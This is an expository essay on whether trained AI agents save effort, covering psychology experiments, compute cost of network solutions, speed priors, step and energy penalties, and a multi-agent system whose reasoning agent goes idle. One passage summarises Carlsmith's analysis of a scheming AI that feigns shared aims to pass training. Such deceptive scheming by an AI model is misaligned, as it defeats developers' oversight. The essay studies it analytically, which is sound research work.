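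The models often lacked that skill. In tasks of five steps, GPT-4o gave the correct answer 90.29% of the time but followed the cheapest route exactly only 13.65% of the time. GPT-5 did so 95.52% of the time on those tasks and less than 75% of the time on longer ones. A model that can't find the cheapest route when told to look for it may ignore a difference in price for that reason alone. A test for laziness therefore needs a second test that gives the agent a strong incentive to pick the cheaper option.

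In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a related test without such an instruction. Twenty language models chose between a shorter and a longer version of a task, then had to do the version they chose.

### Effort in people and animals

Psychologists studied choices about effort long before researchers described neural networks as lazy. Under Zipf's principle of least effort, people weigh present work against future work. Dodds explains that Zipf also thought saving effort for one person could mean more work for another. For example, a speaker would find it easiest to use a single word for everything, but a listener would prefer a different word for each meaning.

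In 1943 the psychologist Clark Hull proposed a narrower principle, the law of less work. If two courses of action have brought the same reward equally often, an animal will "gradually learn to choose the less laborious behavior sequence". Because the rewards are equal, this choice is economical. The delivery robot violates Hull's law on every trip because it follows a bright line down the longer corridor.

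Hull was writing about physical work. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) quote the law and test whether it also holds for mental work. In their first experiment, 43 people chose repeatedly between two decks of cards on a screen. Each card showed a number. If the number was blue, they had to say whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. In the easier deck, the colour matched the previous one 90% of the time. In the harder deck it matched only 10% of the time, so people had to keep switching between the two questions.

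On average, people chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more often than the harder one. Kool and colleagues then ruled out several other reasons for the preference:

- People could not have been trying to leave early, because they had been told that the session would last an hour whatever they did.
- Avoiding mistakes does not explain it either. Fourteen people happened to make errors at a higher rate on the easier deck, and they still chose it on 80% of trials.
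- Twelve people denied noticing any difference between the decks, even after hearing what it was. They chose the easier deck on 71% of trials, so they were probably not trying to please the experimenters.

In the formula's terms, the first two checks make sure that the easier deck did not offer a higher return. The third also shows that people can act on a cost without being aware of it.

A later experiment tested the trade-off between mental effort and time. Players could win by either filling or clearing a board of 88 squares. In many games, the number of filled squares suddenly changed, and the other strategy became quicker. After such a change, players kept to the slower strategy 43% of the time, although they chose the slower one only 34% of the time at the start of a game. Some of them apparently preferred finishing later to making the mental switch, so their play would look wasteful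 to an experimenter who counted only moves.

The preference for easier tasks is fairly consistent but not universal. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, more than 800 people did a similar task and chose the easier option 65% of the time. People with higher IQs avoided the harder option slightly more, which suggests that avoidance isn't just a sign of low ability. However, *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making* reports that people were nearly indifferent when the two options were similarly difficult.

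Choices between equal rewards don't show how much reward people would give up to avoid effort. *The role of cognitive effort in subjective reward devaluation and risky decision-making* tested this by offering people a choice between one credit for shifting their attention once and 2 to 10 credits for shifting it 2 to 6 times. People took the larger offer less often when it required more shifts. Someone who turns down 4 credits for 5 shifts gives up 3 credits to save 4 shifts, so their price of effort is at least 0.75 credits per shift. This choice is laziness as defined here, although few people would call it that.

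Effort sometimes adds value, and *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) collects many examples. Mountaineers value a climb because it is hard, customers will pay more for furniture they have assembled themselves, and animals of many species will work for food when they could get the same food without working. In such cases λ would be negative, or would change sign as effort increased.

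Timing matters too. Marcowski, Białaszek and Winkielman (2025), in *Effort Can Have Positive, Negative, and Nonmonotonic Impacts on Outcome Value*, asked people to choose between money and an item that came with some stair climbing. Among those who had really climbed stairs and could see the item, more climbing lowered its value when the climb was still to come and raised it when the climb was over. Individuals also differed, and for some the value first rose and then fell with effort. To fit all these patterns, Marcowski and colleagues multiply the item's ordinary value by

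1 + ωδ₁E^γ₁ − (1 − ω)δ₂E^γ₂

where E is the effort, ω is the weight on its benefits as opposed to its costs, and the δs and γs set the size and curvature of each. This is more flexible than J − λC, in which every unit of effort costs the same and the cost doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

Experience can change how people value effort. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor*, Clay, Mlynski and colleagues (2022) paid people during a memory task according to a heart measurement of their effort rather than their performance. They later chose harder arithmetic problems than a comparison group did, although they were no longer paid for effort. In *The pleasure of effort*, Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025) repeated this kind of training with 194 people. Those paid for effort showed more activity in a muscle used in smiling after they solved unpaid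 problems, especially hard ones.

All these accounts treat effort as something a person weighs in making a choice. Kukkonen et al. (2025) say mental effort is commonly defined as a decision in which incentives offset an inherent cost. When people call an AI system lazy, they usually imply a similar choice, in which the system could have done more but was deterred by the effort.

### What looks like laziness

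Many causes unrelated to any penalty on effort can lead an agent to do less than its designers hoped. An experimenter can often tell these causes apart by changing one thing about the situation.

| Reason for doing little | What to change | What the agent does if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| It lacks the skill | Raise the reward for success | Fails as often as before |
| It never found the better route | Train it on that route for a while, then offer the choice again | Keeps using the route, even if it takes more effort |
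| It wrongly believes it has finished | Give it an accurate list of what remains | Goes back and finishes |
| It has lost track of its instructions | Repeat them just before they matter | Follows them, although the work is no easier |
| It imitates short human answers | Show it long answers to similar questions | Writes longer answers, although each token costs as much as before |
| Its goal is satisfied early | Make further work cheaper, and separately raise the target | Ignores the lower cost but works towards the higher target |

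A lazy agent, by contrast, would try harder for a larger reward and do more when the work became easier. It might stop even when it knew that part of the task remained, if the remaining reward was too small to justify the effort.

Lack of skill is the most basic alternative explanation for what looks like effort-saving. Inzlicht and colleagues define effort as what mediates between how well somebody could do a task and how well they actually do it. A student who fails an easy algebra problem may not have tried hard enough if they know algebra, but lack of effort doesn't explain the failure if they never learned it. A low score is therefore evidence of laziness only if the experimenter knows what the agent can do. Similarly, people who choose a harder task may not be especially fond of effort. According to *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice*, some people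 make this choice because the harder task barely slows them down.

Premature stopping and forgotten instructions are common complaints about language-model agents. *What Working with Agents Is Teaching Me #2*, an undated personal essay, attributes both to overload. As a task goes on, tool outputs and outdated assumptions pile up, and the agent stops using early instructions and says it has finished before it has. The essay compares this to a person with too much to keep track of, and recommends shorter tasks, written checklists and independent checks. It reports no experiment, but its explanation is easy to test. If a checklist fixes the problem without reducing the effort the task takes, that effort was probably not the cause.

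Short answers are ambiguous for a different reason. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models often left out required parts of a long answer, and calls this laziness. It suggests that developers may have caused this by using human ratings to train the models to be concise. If so, the models were giving the kind of answer that had earned reward, and the omissions need not reflect any penalty for using tokens. A model that had only learned to copy short answers from human writers would make the same omissions without any reward for being concise.

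An agent whose goal is satisfied early is perhaps the easiest to mistake for a lazy one. A robot whose only goal is to water a plant once a day will do nothing for the rest of the day after watering it. But it would cross the whole building for water if the nearest tap were broken, which a very lazy robot would not do.

These explanations can overlap. An agent may lack a skill and also prefer to save effort, and the experimenter then has to fix the lack of skill before measuring that preference.

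### Low spending in training

P4, the last premise in the argument from learning order to laziness, is that a policy that used little effort in training will choose the low-effort option in new situations. The cleaning robot example shows why low effort in training isn't enough to establish this.

Suppose the left dock was always nearer in training. A robot with the rule "turn left" and a robot with the rule "go to the nearer dock" would have taken the same steps and received the same reward in every episode. An observer could not tell from their training record which rule a robot had learned. When the furniture makes the route to the left dock 30 steps long, the robot that turns left walks 30 steps, while the other walks 20 to the other dock.

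If anything, the learning-order claim favours the rule that ignores distance. Turning left requires no information about distance, whereas finding the nearer dock requires estimating and comparing both distances. The fixed turn would therefore be easier to learn in many networks. But if one of the robot's sensors directly indicated which dock was nearer, the rule about distance might be just as easy.

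More varied training would provide better evidence. If the nearer dock had sometimes been on the left and sometimes on the right, a robot that always took the shorter path could not have been relying on a fixed turn. It might still have relied on another cue that correlated with short paths, such as how large the dock appeared in its camera. That rule would fail if the farther dock were big enough to look larger.

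The people in Kool and colleagues' experiments came closer to meeting P4. In one experiment, people did eight runs of trials, and the appearance and position of the two options changed from run to run. They still chose the easier option more often overall, on 67% of trials in one group and 61% in another. A habit of choosing a particular picture or place could not have produced this. But people had to experience the difference in effort first. In another experiment, they had no preference at the start and developed a strong one by the third run. A deployed policy with fixed weights could do the same only if its inputs showed in advance how much effort each option required, or if it stored that information from earlier in the episode.

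An artificial model can show a similar preference. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes a model called MDL-C that does the Stroop task, which involves naming the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. The model has a default policy that favours reading the word and a control policy that can override it. When the model chose between two versions of the task, it avoided the one with more conflicts between word and colour, as people do. However, its designers had trained the control policy to stay close to the default, so overriding the default was penalised from the beginning. The result supports the idea that an agent penalised for effort in training can go on to avoid it. P4 makes the stronger claim that an agent will avoid effort merely because it made little in training.

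## Whether what is easy to learn is cheap to run

P3, the premise that what is easy to learn takes little effort to carry out, fails for the corridor robot, whose easily learned route takes 40 extra steps. The premise might still hold for the computation a network needs to run a learned solution once, as opposed to the training it needed to find it. If it did, training would tend to produce agents that compute less, even if they walked more.

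### The fixed forward pass

A forward pass takes an input through the network once, from the first layer to the last. In a standard network, the designers fix nearly all of the arithmetic in a forward pass before training starts. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights and performs a million multiplications on every pass. Training changes the values of the weights, but not how many there are or how often the network uses them, and an ordinary chip takes as long to multiply by zero as by 0.7.

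Transformers, the design behind today's language models, work in much the same way. A model with 8 billion weights uses each of them for about one multiplication and one addition per token, or roughly 16 billion operations in total. Comparing the token with the earlier text takes more computation, but the amount depends on the text's length, not its difficulty. Some models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, but usually through the same number each time. Predicting the next word of a nursery rhyme therefore takes about as much computation as predicting the next word of a proof, if the preceding texts are equally long.

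In *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, a 2022 forum post, Ivan Vendrov discusses whether trained networks will contain procedures that compare many candidate answers. Vendrov remarks in a comment under the post that gradient descent holds time and memory fixed while favouring small weights. Small weights don't reduce the amount of arithmetic a network does, as explained above in the report of grokking.

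The post also shows why a program's simplicity is a poor guide to how much computation it needs. Human programmers often look for the shortest program that works, and a short program can be extremely slow. Vendrov's example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It takes one sentence to describe, but sorting ten different items takes an average of 3,628,800 shuffles.

Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that most units inside trained transformers output zero on any given input, so software that skipped the zeros could do much less arithmetic. But they also found this in networks trained on random labels, where there is no easy rule to find. The potential reduction in arithmetic therefore seems to come from training in general rather than from learning easy features.

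### Networks that can stop early

The amount of computation varies much more in some other systems. A language model runs another forward pass for every token it writes, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 100 times as many passes as a 10-token one. Designers can also build networks that repeat a computation a variable number of times. Such networks would be a good place to see whether gradient descent by itself favours solutions that need less computation.

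Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a network an extra output that controls how many steps it runs before answering. The training loss was

L + τP

where L is the ordinary loss, P is approximately the number of steps, and τ is a penalty that the designer chooses. Graves added the penalty because a network without one tends to run for as long as it can, which puts off making a prediction that might be wrong.

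One of the tests was parity, the task of deciding whether a list contains an odd or even number of ones. Each list had 64 entries, and the network received them all at once. Without extra steps, it still got almost 40% of the lists wrong after training, compared with 50% for guessing. With extra steps and a penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. At lower penalties, the networks took more steps per answer but learned in fewer training iterations and made fewer mistakes. In this experiment, the solutions that were easier to learn took more computation to run.

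Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, describe a similar problem in Ouro, a family of language models that pass each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. An exit gate gives a probability of stopping after each loop, and the training loss is the average of the losses at the possible stopping points, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the loss on a token is 2.00 after three loops and 1.98 after four. Moving probability to the fourth loop lowers the average slightly, and the training loss includes no penalty for the extra computation. The fourth loop then gets more of the training signal and improves further, so the gate assigns it still more probability, until the model always runs all four loops.

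To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues added a term that favours spreading the probability over several exits. They then trained the gate separately to stop once another loop would lower the loss by less than about 0.005. They mention that exits can also collapse to too few loops, which would reduce computation instead of increasing it. The designers had to train the gates to save computation, but trained gates do save it. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that, at every average depth, models that varied the number of loops from token to token were more accurate than those with a fixed number.

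Saving computation by stopping before the last layer is harder in an ordinary language model. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) estimated the most this could save by assuming advance knowledge of how close each layer's output was to the final one. Four of the six models tested could skip less than 1% of their layers without losing more than about 5% in accuracy. The best, OpenAI's OSS-20B, could skip 7.26% on a test of general knowledge and 4.48% on school mathematics.

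Real systems would save less, because they also have to compute when to stop. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) points out that checking whether the next-token prediction has settled requires a large matrix multiplication. Skipping layers also leaves gaps in the stored information that later tokens use, and the system has to fill them.

### Easy examples and early layers

The best evidence for P3 comes from image classifiers and concerns how many layers a network needs before its prediction settles. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) took a trained network's internal representation of an image after each layer and found the most common label among the 30 training images with the most similar representations. The image's prediction depth is the first layer from which that label matches the network's final prediction and no longer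 changes.

They also recorded when the network learned each image, meaning the training step after which its answer stayed the same. Images learned earlier had lower prediction depths on average. This pattern held for three network designs on four sets of images. For example, the network's answer might settle in an early layer for a typical photograph of a small garden bird, but only in the last layer for a blurred or mislabelled picture.

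Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, applied the same measure to misleading features. For a standard image network, the average prediction depth was 1.1 for pictures in which a white patch in the corner revealed the answer, 2.2 for handwritten digits, 3.9 for clothing and 6.8 for photographs of planes and cars. They then stacked two pictures in each image so that either one gave the right answer, and the network relied on the one with the lower prediction depth. With digits above clothing, its accuracy fell to 50.75%, about chance, when they blanked out the digits. With photographs above clothing, its accuracy was still 98.95% after they blanked out the photographs.

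Learning something early is therefore associated with settling it in few layers, but there are several reasons not to treat this as a saving in computation. The network runs every layer anyway, and Baldock and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it would work as well without the later ones. A shortcut may also change more of the network than its prediction depth suggests. Tsoy (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, found effects throughout image classifiers, with early layers mainly picking up the misleading feature and later layers mainly losing the useful ones.

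The association also depends on how the network is trained. When Baldock and colleagues used a loss that does not reward confident answers and a very small learning rate, the network classified the same training images correctly only in its last layers.

Researchers disagree about whether language models use fewer layers for easy questions. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much this changed later computations. The model did not depend more on its later layers for harder mathematics problems or for questions that required more steps of reasoning. They conclude that these models process everything with "a fixed circuit on a fixed computation budget". *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found little difference between easy and hard tasks,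 even in models trained to write long chains of reasoning.

By contrast, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that models settle words such as "the" in early layers and use later ones to recall facts and to reason. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, found mixed evidence. They gave models short family stories and asked how two people in them were related. Some of the larger models reached plausible answers several layers sooner when the chain of relationships was short, and further training on the task generally made the models' use of depth more adaptive. Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements, since Curth and colleagues looked at a single answer token, whereas Csordás and colleagues averaged over longer answers.

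Even if Curth and colleagues are right, their result is about how hard a question is for a trained model, whereas P3 is about how quickly training finds a solution. None of these language-model studies measured that speed.

### Doing a hundred steps in a few layers

An automaton is a simple machine with a limited number of states that reads inputs one at a time and updates its state after each. Written as an equation, it is

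q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

where q_t is the state after input number t, σ_t is that input, and δ is the update rule. A lamp with a push button is an automaton with two states, and its state after a series of presses is the parity of the number of presses. Followed literally, the rule takes T updates for T inputs, one after another.

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can get the same answers with far fewer layers. Parity needs only one layer. At each position, the attention part of the layer averages the inputs so far, and the number of presses can be worked out from that average. For the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, the average is 0.75, so three of the four inputs were presses. The other part of the layer only has to convert three into "odd".

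Counting fails when the order of the inputs matters, but a slower method works for every automaton. Suppose that the lamp also has an "off" button and that somebody pushes press, press, off, press. Each input is a function from the old state to the new one, and the network can combine neighbouring functions without knowing the state:

- Press followed by press leaves the lamp as it was.
- Off followed by press leaves the lamp on, whatever it was before.
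- Together, the four inputs therefore leave the lamp on.

This takes two rounds instead of four updates. Each further round doubles the number of inputs that one function covers, so 100 inputs take seven rounds. In general, the number of layers grows with the logarithm of T.

Liu and colleagues then trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the answers right on new sequences of the same kind. But training was unstable, and some runs got worse as they went on.

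Here, a "shortcut" is a solution that takes fewer steps in a row, not one that the designers did not intend. Shortcuts reduce serial depth, the number of operations that have to wait for one another. This can make the network much faster on a chip that does many operations at once, but the network doesn't necessarily do less work. A step-by-step machine makes 100 small updates for 100 inputs. Seven layers working at 100 positions make about 700, and the attention part of each layer may also compare every position with itself and all the earlier ones, which is 5,050 pairs. The layers also have to be wider. The one-layer solution for parity needs enough units to store whether each possible count is odd or even, so its width grows with the length of the sequence.

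The transformers were also less reliable. They did worse when the number of presses was unusual for the training data, and their accuracy dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state one input at a time, stayed perfectly accurate. So did transformers that Liu and colleagues trained to write down each state before working out the next. Writing down each state takes more computation, since a sequence of 100 inputs then needs about 100 forward passes.

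The networks had at most 16 layers and had to give all 100 states in a single pass, so they could not carry out the updates one by one. Because this design ruled out the solution with more serial steps, the results don't show that gradient descent preferred the shallow solutions.

### Four combinations

Ease of learning and execution cost can go together in any combination, as these four cases show.

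| | Cheap to run | Costly to run |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | A white patch that gives away the label. The answer settles after about one layer. | Parity with a low penalty on extra steps. The network learns quickly but runs more computation steps per answer. |
| Hard to learn | Parity in one pass of a shallow transformer. Serial depth is low, but training is unstable. | Keeping track of five objects as they change places. Training is unstable, and the network needs more layers. |

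The last case is also one of the automata in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. If a widely held conjecture about computation is right, a transformer of reasonable width needs more layers to solve it as the sequence gets longer.

The table shows that each combination is possible, but not how common it is. The cases come from different architectures and measure computation in different units, and the white patch saves computation only notionally, because the network runs its remaining layers anyway. The two parity cases are the strongest evidence against P3, since the task is the same and only the method of solving it differs. A plausible reason for the difference is that a solution with many small steps can repeat one simple operation, whereas a solution in one pass has to do everything at once.

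### A preference for speed

Training might still favour using less computation for reasons unrelated to ease of learning. Writers on AI risk call a built-in tendency of this kind a speed prior. This interests them because an AI that only pretended to share its developers' aims would need extra reasoning to keep up the pretence, and a strong enough speed prior might prevent such deception.

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two ways speed could matter. In the "contributors to reward" frame, training favours only high reward, and quick reasoning helps because it leaves more computation for earning reward. In the "extra criteria" frame, training favours speed as well as reward, so the faster of two equally successful networks would be more likely to emerge.

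Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, told Carlsmith that these are two views of the same question. Carlsmith was not convinced that the difference is irrelevant, and it matters a great deal for how much computation a trained network uses. If speed only contributes to reward, a network that saves computation on one thing will use it on another, and the total will not change. Only the extra-criteria frame predicts a lower total. But two networks with the same fixed architecture do the same amount of arithmetic, so a preference for less computation cannot favour either one. In Ouro, for example, the amount could vary, and plain training increased it until the designers intervened.

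Carlsmith also estimates how much computation the extra reasoning might take, using the example of a network with 1,000 layers that performs somewhat fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. The estimate assumes that the network needs at least ten steps to work out that doing well in training would serve some hidden goal, and that it does nothing to earn reward until it has finished. Ten steps out of 10,000 is 0.1% of the computation. Carlsmith guesses that storing a more complicated goal would take at most 0.0001% of a very large network's weights, so the extra reasoning seems to use a larger share of the computation than the extra storage does of the weights.

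Carlsmith calls this calculation "very initial and hazy", and mentions several ways it could be wrong. A network that reuses its layers might not fit the assumptions. One with a memory could reach the conclusion once and store it, instead of repeating the reasoning on every pass. The extra reasoning might also run alongside useful work. If it used 1% of the network's width for ten steps while the rest worked on the task, it would take up only 0.001% of the computation. Differences this small might not affect the outcome of training, especially if training has slack, meaning that a network can do slightly worse than the best possible and still survive.

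The ten steps would not lengthen a run of a fixed network, which always performs the same number of steps. They would displace other reasoning, which could make the answer slightly worse. Vendrov makes the same point about search, which uses computation and memory that could have gone into a better policy. But a language model that reasons in text can take longer by writing another paragraph, unless it has a token limit.

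Ten extra steps may not displace much useful reasoning. Csordás and colleagues found that the second half of Llama's layers mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and contributes little to later tokens. If large networks have spare depth of this kind, the extra steps might barely reduce reward.

### What a test of the link would need

To test P3 for computation, an experimenter would need a network that can vary how much it computes and a task with at least two equally accurate solutions. The experimenter would train the network on each solution separately, time how quickly it learns, and count the operations the trained network uses. The loss should not penalize computation, since that penalty could explain the result. If the solutions learned faster usually used fewer operations across many tasks and architectures, P3 would have good support.

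A further test could show whether ease of learning itself reduces the computation a network needs when it runs. Clear pictures may be quick to learn and quick to settle simply because they are clear. Hermann and colleagues made a feature easier to learn by amplifying it, which added no information about the answer. An experimenter could amplify the feature that takes more computation until the network learned it first, then see whether the computation needed to use it changed.

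Graves came closest to such a test, because those networks could stop early. But the experiment varied a penalty on computation instead of how easy a feature was to learn, and the networks that learned faster ran for longer. Baldock and colleagues found the association that P3 predicts, but in networks that could not stop early. The present case for P3 is therefore moderate if effort is measured by the layer at which an image classifier's answer settles, and weak if it is measured by the computation a network actually performs.

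## What makes trained agents economical

Some trained agents save effort, although ease of learning gives little reason to expect it. In the cases researchers have examined closely, the saving usually comes from a term in the training objective or a setting the developers chose.

### A price on each step

The corridor robot walks 50 steps when 10 would be enough because it gets the same reward either way. Designers have two common ways to make the shorter walk score higher.

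One way is discounting, in which the training program multiplies a reward by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step the agent takes before receiving it. A reward of 1 that arrives after n steps is then worth γⁿ. With γ = 0.99, the 10-step delivery is worth about 0.904 and the 50-step delivery about 0.605. The other way is to subtract a penalty for each step. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the two deliveries are worth 0.90 and 0.50.

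The table adds a robot that picks a door at random, on the assumption that a wrong door ends the trip after 10 steps.

| Policy | No price on steps | Discount of 0.99 | Charge of 0.01 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a door at random | 0.5 | 0.452 | 0.40 |
| Follow the bright line | 1 | 0.605 | 0.50 |
| Combine the two signs | 1 | 0.904 | 0.90 |

The objective now clearly makes combining the signs the best policy, but ease of learning still affects whether training finds it. Following the line beats guessing in every column, so the robot will probably learn the line first, as before. With the discount, trying the doors beats following the line only once the robot picks the right one more than about 67% of the time. With the charge, the figure is 60%. A robot that has settled on the line may try the doors too rarely to reach that accuracy. A charge of more than 0.0125 per step would help,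 because even guessing would then beat following the line.

The two methods differ when the destination is far away. At 150 steps, a discounted delivery is still worth about 0.22, so the robot should make it. With a penalty for each step, the same delivery is worth −0.5, so a robot that can stand still without penalty should stay where it is.

Discounting also rewards speed rather than low energy use. Suppose the robot can walk the short corridor in 10 steps, using 1 unit of energy per step, or sprint it in 5 steps, using 4 units per step. With the discount, sprinting is worth 0.951 and walking 0.904, so the robot should sprint, even though that uses twice the energy. If the designers replace the discount with a penalty of 0.01 per unit of energy, walking is worth 0.90 and sprinting 0.80. Designers who want an agent to save energy therefore have to penalize energy use.

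### Robots with and without an energy charge

When training doesn't penalise movement, the controllers of simulated robots tend to drive each motor as hard as possible in one direction and then as hard as possible in the other, which engineers call bang-bang control. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) investigated this behaviour, which engineers had often noticed in trained controllers.

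The explanation comes from the mathematics of optimal control. Let a be the push that a motor gives, between −1 and 1, and let b be how much a push in the positive direction would improve the robot's future reward. If the effect of a push is proportional to its size, the best push at each moment is the one that maximises

ba − c(a)

where c(a) is the cost of pushing. The answer depends on the form of the cost:

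- If pushing is free, the best push is always a full one in the direction of b, however small b is.
- If the cost is the size of the push, |a|, the best choice is no push when b is between −1 and 1, and a full push otherwise.
- If the cost is a², the best push is b/2, up to the limit.

For example, when b is 0.6, the best push is 1 in the first case, 0 in the second and 0.3 in the third. Bang-bang control is also the classic solution for reaching a target in the least time.

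Seyde and colleagues tested how far this applies to learned controllers, using four learning algorithms and eight simulated tasks, six of which did not penalize action. They compared ordinary controllers, which could choose a push of any strength, with controllers that could choose only the two extremes. The restricted controllers generally did about as well. The ordinary ones mostly came to use the extremes anyway, particularly in a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a finger that spins an object. In one task that did penalize action, swinging up a pole on a moving cart, the controller pushed hard to raise the pole and then balanced it with pushes close to zero.

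When Seyde and colleagues penalized large and abrupt actions, movements became smaller and smoother, but the four-legged robot scored lower on its original reward. The penalties did more harm in tasks where reward was rare. Controllers that could push less did so, never found the reward, and ended with a return of zero. Controllers restricted to full pushes could not reduce their penalties, so they kept moving until they found the reward and solved the same tasks.

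A well-chosen energy charge can produce much more graceful movement. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, trained a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg in simulation and then ran the learned policies on the real machine. They gave it no examples of how animals move. Apart from small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, the reward at each moment was

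r = 20v* − 20|v − v*| − 0.04E

where v is the robot's forward speed, v* is the target speed, and E is the power its motors use, estimated as torque times joint speed and added up over 12 motors. The first term is a bonus for staying upright. For a robot that stands still, the first two terms cancel and the reward is zero. A robot that moves at the target speed earns 20v* minus the energy charge. In training, the robot did learn to stand still first and began to move forward later.

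Fu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each of three target speeds, and each policy learned a different gait. They compared the energy these policies used in simulation with that of a conventional controller, which followed footfall patterns that engineers had written by hand.

| Target speed | Gait learned | Energy per metre, learned policy | Energy per metre, conventional controller |
|---|---|---|---|
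| 0.375 m/s | Walk | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 m/s | Trot | 41.2 | 77.2 |
| 1.5 m/s | Bounce, similar to a gallop | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The energy saving is about 65% at the lowest speed but only 3% at the highest. The comparison also somewhat favours the learned policies, because the conventional controller did not choose its leg swings to save energy. Removing the energy term provides stronger evidence. All the policies that Fu and colleagues trained without it tapped their feet rapidly, which wastes energy and could burn out a real robot's motors. Their training discounted later rewards by a factor of 0.998 per step, but this did not prevent the tapping.

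Even so, the energy penalty was not enough by itself. On flat simulated ground, all ten training runs with the penalty produced unstable gaits, and good gaits appeared only when the ground was slightly uneven. When one network had to learn every speed at once, it learned to walk and trot but not to bounce, so it trotted at high speeds, where trotting wastes energy. Fu and colleagues think the combined task was too hard to optimise, and they solved the problem by first training the network to imitate the three separate policies. As with the corridor robot, a low-energy solution scored better on the objective, but training did not find it without help.

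### A weighting that can favour short conversations

The arithmetic of training can also create pressure to do less, even if nobody includes it in the reward. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a likely example in ReMA, a system in which two language-model agents solve mathematics problems together. The meta-thinking agent plans and checks, and the reasoning agent is supposed to do the calculations. They take turns, share weights and differ only in their instructions. The reward depends only on the final answer.

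After training, the reasoning agent often contributed almost nothing. In one problem, the agents had to count the ways to arrange the letters of ELLIPSE. The meta-thinking agent overlooked the second E and worked out 2,520 by itself, when the correct answer is 1,260. The reasoning agent first returned a blank and later repeated 2,520. Researchers already knew that some members of a team can end up idle, but mainly from teams whose members all act at once.

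To measure each agent's contribution, Zhang and colleagues blocked the model from attending to one turn and recorded how much its predictions for the next turn changed. Before training, both agents had substantial influence. During training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the meta-thinking agent's grew.

Their explanation concerns how the training program turns rewards into changes to the weights:

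1. The program generates a group of complete conversations, or runs, for each question.
2. It compares each run's reward with the group's average. The rescaled difference is the run's advantage, A, which is positive for a run that did better than average.
3. It makes the text of every turn in a run more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.
4. It divides the change for each turn by T, the number of turns in that run.

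Dividing by T keeps long runs from dominating training. But suppose two runs start with the same plan. In one, the reasoning agent returns a blank and the run ends after 2 turns. In the other, it does some real work and the run takes 6 turns. Both reach the right answer and have an advantage of 1. The program multiplies the change for the blank reply by 1/2 and the change for the useful reply by 1/6, so the blank reply gets three times as much reinforcement. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shorter run gets the larger update unless the longer one's contribution, before the division, is at least three times as large.

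When both runs have negative advantages, their formula implies that training penalises the shorter run more, although they say this run also benefits here because training penalises it less. If A is −1, the program multiplies the penalty by 1/2 for the short run and by 1/6 for the long one, so it discourages the blank reply three times as strongly.

This matters because failures can cancel the effect of successes. Suppose that short and long runs both succeed three-quarters of the time. Before rescaling, the advantage is 0.25 for a success and −0.75 for a failure, so three successes and one failure add up to zero, and the total stays zero whether it is divided by 2 or by 6. The weighting favours short runs only when both kinds of run do better than the group's average, for instance after a good opening plan, and it favours long runs after a bad one. The bias is real, but the theorem alone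 does not show that it would make an agent idle.

Zhang and colleagues also observed that, in the first 20 training steps, runs with blank or copied replies had fewer turns than other runs. This fits their explanation, but a blank reply might shorten a conversation just by giving the other agent nothing to discuss.

They tested four versions of the system on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a model with 7 billion weights.

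| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Both agents before training | 75.0 |
| After ordinary ReMA training | 74.4 |
| After ReMA training, with instructions not to give trivial replies | 75.6 |
| After training with the full method | 78.4 |

The fall from 75.0 to 74.4 amounts to three problems, which could easily be chance. The full method solved 20 more problems than ordinary ReMA training, which is better evidence of an improvement. But the full method combines three changes: it removes the division by T, rewards turns that influence later ones, and lets the reasoning agent discard its earlier work and start again.

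Tests of the method's individual parts suggest that the division by T is only one cause of the problem. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of problems, the full method scored 52.34. It scored 47.85 when Zhang and colleagues put the division back, and 45.31 when they left the division out but stopped rewarding influence. They acknowledge that removing the division reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Another likely cause is the shared reward, which gives an idle agent full credit for its partner's work.

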